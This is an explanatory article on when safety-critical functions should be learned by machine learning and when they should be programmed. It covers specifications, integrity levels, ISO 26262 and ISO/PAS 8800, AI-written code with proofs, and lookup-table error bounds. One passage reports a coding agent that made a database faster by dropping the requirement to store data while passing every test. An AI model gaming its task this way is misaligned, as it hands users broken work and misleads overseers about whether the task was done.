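# When to Use Machine Learning and When to Use Conventional Code in Safety-Critical Systems

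## How safety-critical software is checked, and what changes when it is learned

A system's function is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Anti-lock brakes, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators and airliner flight controls all perform such functions. Software has run many of these functions for decades, and people have nearly always written it by hand. Someone specifies what the function must do, a programmer writes instructions that do it, and others check the instructions against the specification. With machine learning, engineers instead collect examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, and an algorithm adjusts a general-purpose formula until it comes close to reproducing those outputs.

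Engineers write the behaviour of a conventional component as code, a formula or a table, and can check it against a specification. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, so no programmer has written that behaviour down. The choice between them affects how much anyone can later prove about the system.

### A heater cut-off, from hazard to test

Safety engineers start by listing hazards, which are possible sources of harm. In an electric water heater, one hazard is water that boils and bursts the tank. A cut-off guards against this by switching off the heating element when the water gets too hot. Engineers rate the risk of each hazard by combining how often it could do harm with how bad the harm would be. Some risk always remains, and the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts a system as safe once its risk is below the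 level that society tolerates.

The engineers next write a safety requirement, for instance that the element must be off whenever the water is at 80 °C or above. This is a partial specification, because every acceptable design must satisfy it but it leaves open what happens at 60 °C. A heater that never switched on would comply. To program the cut-off, someone has to define the remaining cases. The permitted inputs might be sensor readings from 0 to 120 °C, plus a signal for "no valid reading". The output is then "on" below 80 °C, and "off" at 80 °C or above or without a valid reading. This is a complete specification, because it defines exactly one correct output for every permitted input.

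The code is a single line: `heater_on = reading_valid and temperature < 80`. A reviewer can check that it matches the specification. Testers then try 79.9, 80.0 and 80.1 °C, both ends of the range, and an unplugged sensor. The team also records which code and test belong to each requirement, and which requirement each line of code comes from. This practice, called traceability, exposes forgotten requirements and code that nobody asked for.

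All of this is verification, which checks that the product meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification itself is right, for example whether 80 °C is low enough if the hottest water is well away from the sensor. Engineers often draw the sequence as a V, with requirements and design going down the left arm, code at the bottom, and tests going up the right arm. Maintenance and certification paperwork follow.

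Test teams also measure code coverage, the share of statements or branches that their tests run. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that covering more statements improves the chance of finding a fault. Coverage is informative for conventional code because many inputs follow the same path. Readings of 20 °C and 60 °C take the same path through the cut-off, so a correct result for one is good evidence that the other will be correct too.

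### Integrity levels

How much of this work a team must do depends on the function's integrity level, which is based on how bad a failure would be. Industry, car makers and aircraft makers each have their own scale. The car and aircraft scales both use letters, but the strictest level is D for cars and A for aircraft.

| Scale | Field | Least strict | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL (safety integrity level) | Industry | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
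| ASIL (automotive safety integrity level) | Cars | ASIL A | ASIL D |
| DAL (development assurance level) | Aircraft | DAL E | DAL A |

The National Academies suggest, for example, SIL 1 for the traffic lights at an intersection and SIL 4 for electronic flight controls. A higher level means more redundancy, more testing and tighter limits on the design. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aerospace, car and rail companies, cites the rule that no single failure may cause a large transport aircraft to lose its flight control function, and that this loss may not happen more than once per billion flight hours (a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour).

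Developers show that their software meets such a figure by following development rules rather than by counting failures, on the principle that stricter rules leave fewer mistakes. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, treats software errors as systematic, which means that each has a definite cause and a design change removes it. For example, if a programmer typed `>` instead of `<` in the cut-off, correcting the symbol removes that error permanently.

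### How engineers make a learned component

The cut-off doesn't need machine learning. But the manufacturer might want to leave out the sensor inside the tank and instead estimate the hottest water temperature from the power drawn, the water flow and the temperature of the casing. This is a regression problem, which means estimating a numerical output from inputs. The method can be anything from a straight line to a neural network. With supervised learning, in which every example includes the correct output, the manufacturer would proceed as follows.

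1. **Data.** Engineers run heaters in a laboratory with a thermometer in the tank. Each record pairs the inputs with the true temperature, the "label".
2. **Held-out test set.** They put part of the records aside, and the training never touches these.
3. **Training.** They choose a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two. A neural network, built from layers of simple units that each compute a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, can have millions. An algorithm changes the parameters step by step to reduce a "loss", a score for the model's errors on the training records.
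4. **Test.** They run the trained model on the held-out records and measure its error there.
5. **Freezing.** They fix the parameters and move the model to the processor in the product. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives the moved version its own name, the inference model, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The distinction has a practical side, since a small processor may use coarser arithmetic and produce slightly different outputs.

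For regression the usual loss is the average squared error. If *h*(*xᵢ*) is the model's estimate for record *i*, *yᵢ* the true value and *m* the number of records, training looks for the parameters that make

(1/*m*) · Σ (*h*(*xᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)²

as small as possible. It rarely reaches zero. Delseny and colleagues trace the remaining error to three places: the chosen formula may be unable to express the true relation, the records are only a sample of what can happen, and the algorithm may stop short of the best parameters.

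In offline learning, training ends before the component enters service, and the component's behaviour is fixed from then on. In online learning, the parameters keep changing with the data that arrive in operation, so the model in use is no longer the one that was tested. Delseny and colleagues limit their analysis to offline supervised learning, as a reasonable first step towards certification.

Conventional methods can also do the heater's regression, for example with a lookup table, which is a stored list of inputs and their outputs with a rule for interpolating between entries. The manufacturer could fill the table by measuring the tank temperature at a few hundred combinations of power, flow and casing temperature, and engineers could inspect every entry.

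A surrogate model is a faster or smaller approximation of a calculation or table that gives the right answers but takes too long to compute or too much memory to store. It may be learned or conventional. Engineers can measure a surrogate's errors directly by comparing its outputs with the original's, which they cannot do for a model whose true outputs are known only for the test records.

### Where the chain breaks

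Traceability is the first thing lost when software is learned. Each line of the cut-off code traces back to a sentence in the specification, but a trained network has perhaps a million parameters, none of which traces back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on aviation certification and AI, locates the break in the low-level design, which connects the requirements to the source code in conventional software. In a learned component, the training process and the parameters replace the source code, and the requirements document specifies neither.

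The same paper attributes the problem to outputs that vary from run to run, which is less convincing for the components discussed here because a frozen network ordinarily returns the same output for the same input. Chance affects the network earlier, through the sample of data and the course of training, and no one can fix the resulting errors the way a programmer fixes a wrong comparison sign. Retraining may remove one wrong output and create another. Delseny and colleagues conclude that software standards written for systematic errors do not, in their present form, fit learned software.

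The National Academies observe that in practice a set of training examples replaces the written functional specification, and that this set will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of inputs. For inputs the examples don't cover, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar outputs. The data can also introduce requirements that nobody intended. The academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely heavily on snow in the background.

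Some functions are also hard to specify in words. Delseny and colleagues try to specify a pedestrian detector using a dictionary. The definition "a person going on foot" excludes people in wheelchairs, and looking up "person" leads to "human" and further definitions, none of which a programmer could code. For functions like this, the examples may be the most exact specification available.

Code coverage fails for a different reason. A network runs the same instructions whatever the input, so almost any single image gives 100 per cent coverage, even one that the network gets wrong. Delseny and colleagues point out that covering every parameter would not help, because the network's behaviour comes from all the parameters acting together. Testers could treat two heater readings from the same group as interchangeable, but nobody knows how to divide camera images into groups where a correct result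 for one image means that the network will get the others right. Researchers have proposed counting how many of a network's units the tests activate. This shows whether the tests exercise different parts of the network, but units have no requirements attached to them, so activating one does not show that the network meets any requirement.

The existing standards still apply to the program that executes the network, because it is ordinary code. Some learned models are much easier to check than others. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and engineers can write out a small trained tree as a list of rules and review it line by line. For models that can't be reviewed this way, EASA proposes "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training and the model's performance on new inputs. These checks build confidence in the model as a whole, but engineers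 still can't trace its individual parameters to requirements.

### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose the learned temperature estimate is tested on 1,000 held-out records. On 999 of them the model is wrong by 0.5 °C, and on the last it estimates 65 °C when the water is at 95 °C. The average error is still only about 0.53 °C, even though a cut-off that relied on this model would have left the element on in that last case.

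A cruder method is often wrong by nearly 2 °C, so its average error is larger, but it is never wrong by more than 2 °C anywhere in the permitted range. Such a limit is called an error bound. The engineers can use it to set the cut-off at an estimate of 78 °C, so that the true temperature cannot reach 80 °C with the element still on. They cannot correct for the first method's errors in this way, because its test score does not show how large the next error will be. Where the physics is simple enough, as with a vehicle's stopping distance, engineers can calculate an error bound.

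Training is designed to reduce average error. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) argues that this is not always enough when safety is at stake. Rare conditions appear in few training records or none, so the output in those conditions depends on the formula the engineers happened to choose. An average also describes performance over many cases, while a particular machine meets a limited number of them, one at a time. Developers can penalize dangerous errors more heavily during training or require higher accuracy in the scenarios that matter most. Both measures help, but neither limits how large a single error can be.

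Any statement about average or worst-case error holds only within an operating domain, the range of inputs and conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the heater, the domain might cover mains voltage, water flow and room temperature. The permitted range of one quantity may depend on the value of another.

The domain also determines how often a system with a given test score fails in service. Tests measure mistakes per input, but safety targets are expressed in failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues convert one to the other for a pedestrian detector that errs once in a thousand cases. In a city, with one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once in 17 hours of driving. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same detector fails once in 1,000 hours.

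Both figures are far from 10⁻⁹. The National Academies compare that target with a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test on which 5 per cent is considered excellent, and call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, since one figure is an error rate per image and the other is a failure rate for a subsystem, but the difference in units does not explain a gap of more than seven powers of ten.

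Theory is of limited help. A classic theorem for yes-or-no classification, by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, limits how far the average error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. This limit is roughly proportional to √(*V*/*N*), where *V* measures the complexity of the model and *N* is the number of training examples. Delseny and colleagues calculate that a model with a *V* of 100,000 would need about 10¹⁵ examples for the limit to fall to one in 100,000. Tighter limits exist for some cases, but they too concern the average error, and they assume that the new data resemble the training data.

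When software has too many possible inputs to test them all, more testing cannot show that it handles every one correctly. When engineers can test every input, they can at least find every error. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to stand in for the decision tables of two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Their best designs matched at least 97 per cent of the entries, but the team still had to store the mismatched entries in a lookup table, because a single wrong entry could turn an aircraft towards the other one.

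### Two questions for every function

The cut-off does not need learning. Engineers can specify it, and under a rule proposed for car software, engineers would program anything they can specify. It is less clear whether the temperature estimate needs learning, because a table might do just as well, and so might buying the sensor. For recognising a person in a camera image, no one has a complete specification to program from.

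To decide whether a function that needs machine learning may depend on it, Delseny and colleagues compare the model's own uncertainty with the risk acceptable for the system. If the uncertainty is much larger, more careful engineering of the model will not be enough, and something independent of the model has to catch its errors. Regulators may also set the limit by integrity level, as EASA does by excluding learned components from DAL A and B for now.

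Suppose the heater's manufacturer trains a model to predict when a household will want hot water and to heat the tank in advance. Nobody could completely specify a family's habits, so there is a case for learning, and a wrong prediction means a cold shower. The one-line cut-off stays between the model and the element as a runtime guard, a simple conventional component that checks or overrides a learned one while the system runs. Because the cut-off is independent of the model, the 80 °C requirement depends on the cut-off alone. If the learned temperature estimate replaced the sensor that feeds the cut-off, the guard would depend on the model, and a single estimate of 65 °C while the water was too hot would stop the guard from working.

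## A proposed rule for car software: program it if it can be specified

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) proposed a rule for when a car maker may train a safety-critical component instead of programming it. They wanted to add the rule to the car standard ISO 26262, which was designed for software written by people. The software part of the standard names 83 methods for developing and checking code. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed its requirements to see which still made sense for a component trained on labelled examples, and drafted a new requirement wherever they found a gap.

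### The decision gate

A year earlier, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had suggested a looser form of the rule, under which the standard could require conventional programming for any function that engineers can fully specify. The paper recommended machine learning for functions that they can't fully specify, such as those that involve perceiving the surroundings. The standard would then have to relax its demand for a complete specification.

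The 2018 version is a numbered requirement, MLIN1, which applies before training begins. The team must assess whether a safety requirement needs a learned component or whether a programmed one would be acceptable. If a programmed one is acceptable, "programming shall be used rather than ML". Salay and Czarnecki call this a decision gate, and their test is whether engineers can completely specify the safety requirement.

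Even a large training set fails this test, because it is always incomplete. Checking that the model reproduces its training examples doesn't verify the model either, because it was trained to reproduce them.

The gate applies to each safety requirement separately, and some of a component's outputs may not affect safety. An object detector might draw a box around each object and also label it "car" or "dog". If only the boxes matter for safety, the labels don't need the same rigour. Engineers also return to the gate when a learned component fails, because the first question on Salay and Czarnecki's checklist is whether a programmed implementation would deal with the failure.

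Engineers can apply this rule only if they have divided the system into components with their own requirements. Some developers have instead trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, which leaves no separate components to apply the rule to. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such "end-to-end" learning. Even if someone could identify parts of the network with separate functions, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them and invalidate an earlier safety assessment of those parts.

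### Obstacles and pedestrians

Salay and Czarnecki explain the test with two similar-sounding requirements. They think engineers could precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it using signal processing and a suitable combination of sensors, such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). They see no way to do the same for "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian.

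One possible definition of a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up. Almost anything that fits this description is a pedestrian, so the condition is sufficient, but it isn't necessary, because it excludes a person in a wheelchair or someone whose head is hidden behind a sign. Being less than eight feet tall is a necessary condition, but it is also true of many other things, such as dogs and dustbins. The first condition also relies on terms like "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian" is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, and Delseny and colleagues had the same difficulty with their dictionary.

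The requirement to detect every obstacle within 10 metres is incomplete, because a detector that always reported an obstacle would meet it. Engineers also have to define when the detector should report a clear road, which means deciding how large an obstacle must be and whether a plastic bag counts. They can write these decisions down in terms of size, position and distance, which sensors can measure. Spray or a dark, poorly reflecting surface may still cause sensor errors, but engineers can then say which output was wrong and why.

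### Splitting and strengthening

When part of a function fails the test, Salay and Czarnecki suggest two ways to keep the learned part small. One is to split the component. If a component has to detect both obstacles and pedestrians, engineers can program the obstacle detection and train a model only to detect pedestrians.

A Swedish battery project is an example of this split. An electric car has to estimate its battery's state of charge, which is how full the battery is as a percentage of capacity. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined a learned component that makes this estimate. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. They therefore paired the estimator with a conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block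 the estimator's output. The monitor is simple enough to develop to a high integrity level. They add that the estimator keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene for every way the estimator can fail. In their analysis the estimator keeps some, including detecting readings that are stuck at a plausible value.

The other way is to replace the requirement with a stricter one that engineers can specify. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians. If the purpose is to avoid hitting pedestrians, the obstacle requirement is enough, and no component has to recognise a person. Salay and Czarnecki also point out that this fails if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, because it then needs to know which is a pedestrian.

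Whatever remains learned still gets as much specification as possible. Salay and Czarnecki would have engineers write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the training and test data. A partial specification can take the form of a precondition and a postcondition. If *F* is the component's function, then for every input *I*,

if *I* satisfies the precondition, then the pair (*I*, *F*(*I*)) must satisfy the postcondition.

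The eight-foot limit fits this form, since the component must output "no pedestrian" for anything taller. An invariant is another kind of constraint, which requires the output to stay the same when a change *g* is made to the input, so that *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). For example, shifting an image one pixel to the right should not change how a pedestrian is classified. Engineers can use such constraints to check the data, choose a type of model that satisfies them by design, and penalise violations during training. A runtime guard can also reject a detected "pedestrian" that is nine feet tall.

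### How much assurance is lost

Salay and Czarnecki also calculated how many of the standard's checking methods a team can no longer use when it has no specification, or when nobody can read the implementation. Bayesian networks, which link named quantities such as "temperature" and "precipitation type" by probabilities, are fairly readable, but neural networks are not.

They took the methods that ISO 26262 recommends for verification, and separately those for testing. A recommended method has a weight *R* of 1, and a highly recommended one a weight of 2. *C* is 1 if engineers could still use the method under the given condition and 0 if they could not. For integrity level *a*, the score is

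*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*),

with both sums running over all the methods *m*. Suppose there were only two verification methods, a highly recommended inspection and a recommended simulation. A team with an unreadable network could run the simulation but not the inspection, and would score 1/(2 + 1), or about 0.33. The published scores are averages over the four car integrity levels, which differ very little from one another.

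| Condition | Verification methods remaining | Testing methods remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Losing the specification rules out about half of the testing methods and about half of the verification methods. An unreadable implementation hardly affects testing, because a tester who knows the right output doesn't need to see how the component produced it. But it rules out three-quarters of the verification methods, including walk-throughs and inspections, in which people read the implementation.

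A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation. The table has no row for this case, but lacking both can't leave more methods available than lacking one, so the scores can be no higher than 0.26 and 0.52. The second row describes a network trained to reproduce a table or calculation that engineers already trust. Such a network can be tested almost as thoroughly as code, although Christensen and colleagues still found wrong entries in theirs.

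The scores measure how much of the standard's set of techniques still applies, not how much risk is added. A method that finds most faults counts the same as one that finds few if the standard recommends both equally. The 2017 paper reached a similar result with a simpler count. Of the 34 techniques in ISO 26262 for individual software units, about 40 per cent did not apply to learned components at all, and others would need adapting.

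### A missing model or a missing algorithm

Engineers sometimes know exactly what the right output is but have no program that can compute it in time. This case is central to the criteria that Simeone (2018) presents for communications engineering in *A Very Brief Introduction to Machine Learning With Applications to Communication Systems*. To design an algorithm conventionally, engineers study the problem, build a mathematical model of its physics, and derive the algorithm from the model. Simeone suggests considering machine learning when this approach fails, which can happen in two ways.

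In a model deficit, nobody understands the problem well enough to write a mathematical model of it. Simeone's example is predicting which content people will want, so that a network can store it near them. In an algorithm deficit, a good model exists, but the algorithms derived from it are too complex to use. For example, a radio receiver has to work out from a distorted signal which message was sent. For some channels, engineers know the physics and can define the best possible decoder, but running it would take too much computation. A small neural network may perform almost as well with much less computation.

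Simeone adds five more conditions. Enough training data must exist or be obtainable. The task must not require logic or common sense, nor a detailed explanation of each decision. The thing being learned must stay the same long enough for engineers to collect data and train a model on it. Finally, the task must tolerate some error, unless the problem is an algorithm deficit and engineers can measure performance by simulating the known model.

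| Situation | Salay and Czarnecki | Simeone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can specify the function and run a program for it | Program it | Program it |
| They can specify it, but the known algorithm is too slow | Program it, if a programmed version is acceptable | Consider learning, and check it by simulation |
| They cannot specify or model it | Learn it, with partial specifications and data requirements | Consider learning only if the task tolerates error |

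Simeone is more lenient than Salay and Czarnecki towards learning when only the algorithm is missing, and stricter when the model is missing. A pedestrian detector would fail at least the last of his conditions, because the consequences of an error are too serious. Simeone was writing about communication networks, where a wrong output usually leads to a retransmission, and he could leave such tasks alone. Salay and Czarnecki were dealing with an industry that had already decided to build self-driving cars, so they had to say how to make a learned pedestrian detector as safe as possible.

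### Objections to the rule

The test does not match the wording of the requirement. MLIN1 requires programming wherever a programmed component would be acceptable, while the test checks only whether a complete specification exists. In regression, the two can lead to different decisions. In the battery case, everybody agrees that the right output is the true state of charge. But two batteries of different ages may give the same sensor readings and hold different charges, so the inputs don't determine one correct output, and the function fails a strict reading of the test. Conventional methods have nevertheless estimated charge for years, by adding up the current that flows in and out, by measuring the voltage at rest, or from a physical model of the cell. If one of them is accurate enough, MLIN1 as worded requires programming, whatever the result of the test. The wording is the better guide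 here, because lacking a complete specification is not in itself a reason to train a function, even though having one is a good reason to program it.

A complete specification can also be wrong. Suppose engineers define an obstacle as anything that rises more than 30 cm above the road. A person lying on the road may be lower than that, so the programmed detector would ignore them. Verification would not catch the error, because the code matches the specification. A learned detector could make the same mistake if its training data contained nobody lying down, but a reviewer can find and question a 30 cm threshold in a document much more easily than they can notice a gap in a million images. The risk of a wrong specification is therefore a reason to do more validation, but only a weak reason to use machine learning.

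Strengthening a requirement can also create new hazards. A car that stops for every obstacle will stop for plastic bags, and an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. Salay and Czarnecki allow strengthening only if the stricter requirement "still provides acceptable functionality", which covers this problem in principle. But engineers must then compare the risk of hitting an obstacle with the risk of stopping needlessly before they can decide whether the stricter requirement is safe. A shuttle at walking pace can make many needless stops with little danger. At 120 km/h the same requirement might make the car more dangerous, so the case for recognising what the obstacle is becomes much stronger.

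The hardest objection is that the rule can lead to more injuries. Suppose a programmed function causes five injuries per million journeys, a learned alternative causes two in tests, and the limit for acceptable risk is ten. Under MLIN1, developers would choose the programmed version because its risk is acceptable, even though the tests suggest it would cause three more injuries per million journeys. This follows from the standard's definition of safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which requires a design to meet a risk threshold but not to be the safest available.

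Part of the answer is that the figures rest on different evidence. The five may come from an analysis of the whole operating domain, and the two from a sample of journeys, which would be weak evidence about rare conditions. When the difference is small and the test limited, it makes sense to choose the function that engineers can analyse. If millions of journeys in service confirmed the difference, that argument would weaken, and a team that still followed the rule would be choosing the design that hurts more people. MLIN1 doesn't allow for such evidence. It works best as a default, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to train the component.

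### What ISO/PAS 8800 adopted

In December 2024, ISO published official guidance on AI in cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses on machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers much of what Salay and Czarnecki wanted. It has clauses on deriving safety requirements for AI systems and on setting requirements for data sets and checking them, and an annex that analyses where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. Its division of work is also close to theirs. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the trained model and the AI system around it come under ISO/PAS 8800, while the rest of the vehicle function, including a programmed step that prepares the model's inputs, stays under ISO 26262.

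ISO/PAS 8800 has no obvious counterpart to the decision gate. Neither its introduction nor its list of clauses mentions a step where the team must show that it needs AI, and the clause with the closest title is about selecting AI technologies. The introduction gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. Conventional code has controlled engines for decades, so MLIN1 might well have ruled out AI for this component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) does set out a decision process, but it is for deciding whether ISO/PAS 8800 applies, which depends on whether AI contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function.

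ISO says it avoids firm rules because the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, a documented case that its AI system is safe enough. According to the introduction, ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI technology, a category taken from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. A car maker may therefore train a component that it could have programmed, provided it can argue convincingly that the result is safe. This allows a learned component that would harm fewer people, but it removes the pressure to try the simpler design first.

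This approach relies on someone having already determined how reliable the component must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been converted into error rates for the AI component. The paper finds that this conversion has not been done for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and hand back to the driver on request. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) also judges the guidance incomplete for using language models in vehicles. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026.

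### When AI writes the program

When Salay and Czarnecki wrote their rule, choosing to program a function meant paying people to write and check the code. AI systems now do much of this work. The 2017 paper defined a programmed component as one implemented in a programming language, whether a person or a machine produced the code. By that definition, code written by an AI counts as programmed, as long as the AI itself does not run in the car.

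Google has used such code to schedule work in its data centres. Its AlphaEvolve system found a short rule of thumb that helps decide which machines should run which jobs. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. VentureBeat reports that the evaluator for this task was a simulator of the data centres based on past workloads. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

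Google deployed readable code for scheduling instead of the obvious alternative, a learned policy, which is typically a neural network that makes each scheduling decision. Google DeepMind lists the code's advantages as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". The scheduler has no complete specification, since nobody can say which placement of jobs is the only correct one. It therefore falls in the first row of Salay and Czarnecki's table, where half of the verification methods remain, compared with at most about a quarter for a neural network. Scheduling is not safety-critical, and a bad decision mainly wastes computing time, so the preference for readable code would matter more in a car.

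Other work on scheduling supports the same conclusion. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for programs in a small language designed for scheduling strategies, then tune the numbers in them automatically. People can read and edit the resulting programs. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), four AI coding agents wrote programs for ordering jobs that all pass through the same series of machines. On 60 practice problems with 100 or 200 jobs, an established human-designed method was on average 3.0 per cent worse than the best known solutions. The agents' programs reduced this gap to between 1.0 and 1.7 per cent. They also beat both human-designed methods in the comparison on 180 new problems with 300 to 800 jobs, so the improvement was not limited to the problems used in development.

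A program found by maximising a score can exploit gaps in the score, much as a network can rely on snow to recognise bears. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed every test. Someone could have spotted the problem by reading the code, which is an advantage over a network, but this helps only if someone does read it.

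### Proofs for AI-written code

Formal verification provides stronger assurance than reading or testing code. It is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers, and a separate program checks each step. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification has long been too expensive for almost everyone.

Earlier AI models also did worse on proofs than on code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites results for OpenAI's o3 on 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. The model wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks but completed the proof for only 4.9 per cent. In later tests on a larger set of tasks, unmodified language models had success rates of 27 per cent in Lean and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language whose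 tools automate more of the proving.

By October 2026, the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries in a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The team started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. They converted each test into a formal statement that no input would cause a crash, and Claude proved it for the compiled code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points and apply to inputs under 64 MB, using a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

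"Does not crash" is a weak, partial specification for a safety function. A heater cut-off that never switched the element off would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this type, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Some proofs establish more than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the same project, Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to its published specification. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with proofs checked by the Verus tool. The interpreter is closer to what a car maker would need, which is new code with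 a proof that it meets its specification.

People then have to get the specification right. Lorica gives the example of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. That property alone would also hold for a program that didn't compress anything. *SWE-Proof* (2026) extends machine-checked proofs to realistic programming tasks, in which people state what they want in vague everyday language. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) warns that a model may be good at writing specifications and at writing code for a given specification, but unable to do both steps in sequence from a plain-language request.

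As code and proofs become easier to produce, more functions count as programmable under MLIN1. A team with a complete specification has less reason to train a network just because the program would take too long to write or verify. AI search may also find a fast enough program where Simeone would have diagnosed an algorithm deficit. Even when a team can only score the results, as in scheduling, the search can still produce code that people can read. Pedestrian detection benefits much less, because proving the code correct requires a definition of a pedestrian, which an AI that writes code does not supply.

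Car makers would also have to decide how far to trust the tools. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. If the code has a machine-checked proof, engineers don't need to trust the AI that wrote the code, but they do depend on the proof checker and on the statement it checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematicians' blog post, recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code. It also mentions that Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through.

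## Stopping distance: a regression problem that needs no machine learning

Stopping distance passes Salay and Czarnecki's test easily. An automatic brake has to start while there is still room to stop, so it needs to know how far the vehicle will travel. At speed *v* the vehicle covers *t*·*v* during the reaction time *t*, and then *v*²/(2*a*) while the brakes slow it at a constant deceleration *a*:

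*d*(*v*) = *t*·*v* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a reaction time of 1 s and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the stopping distance in metres is *v* + *v*²/6, where *v* is the speed in m/s. The example covers speeds from 0 to 80 m/s (288 km/h), and the distance at the top speed is 1,146.7 m. The formula is a complete specification, and the program is one line: `distance = t*v + v*v/(2*a)`.

Engineers who have the formula should use it. If each distance instead came from an hour-long simulation, they would have to calculate some distances in advance and estimate the others, which is a regression problem. The formula gives the correct distance at every speed, so engineers can use it to measure each regression method's error exactly. The direction of the error also matters, because an estimate that is too short can cause a collision, while one that is too long makes the vehicle brake early.

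### A table with 17 entries

The simplest method is a lookup table with an entry every 5 m/s and straight lines in between. These are six of its 17 entries:

| Speed (m/s) | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 75 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 0 | 9.17 | 86.67 | 129.17 | 1,012.50 | 1,146.67 |

At 22.5 m/s, halfway between two entries, the table gives 107.92 m. The formula gives 106.88 m, so the table's distance is 1.04 m too long.

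To find the largest error anywhere, take two neighbouring entries at speeds *v*₀ and *v*₁, a step *h* apart. The error, table minus formula, is zero at both. In between, the table is straight and the formula has the constant second derivative 1/*a*, so the error must be

*e*(*v*) = (*v* − *v*₀)(*v*₁ − *v*)/(2*a*).

This is largest in the middle, where both brackets equal *h*/2, and there it equals *h*²/(8*a*). With *h* = 5 and *a* = 3 that is 25/24, or 1.04 m. For other smooth functions the second derivative varies, and its largest size gives the general error bound for straight-line interpolation:

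|error| ≤ (*h*²/8) · max |*d*″|

Since *h* is squared, halving the step divides the bound by four, so 33 entries would bring it down to 0.26 m.

Both brackets in *e*(*v*) are positive between the entries, so the table never underestimates the distance. The curve is convex (it bends upwards), so a straight line between two of its points lies above it. Engineers can therefore use the table without adding a safety margin. If they round the entries to 0.1 m, they should round up so that the table still never underestimates the distance. This raises the bound to 1.14 m.

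The bound applies only to the difference between the table and the formula, and the formula may not match actual stopping distances. On ice, where the deceleration might be only 1 m/s², a vehicle at 30 m/s needs 480 m to stop, but the table gives 180 m. Validation is the step that should find this mistake.

### Deceleration as a second input

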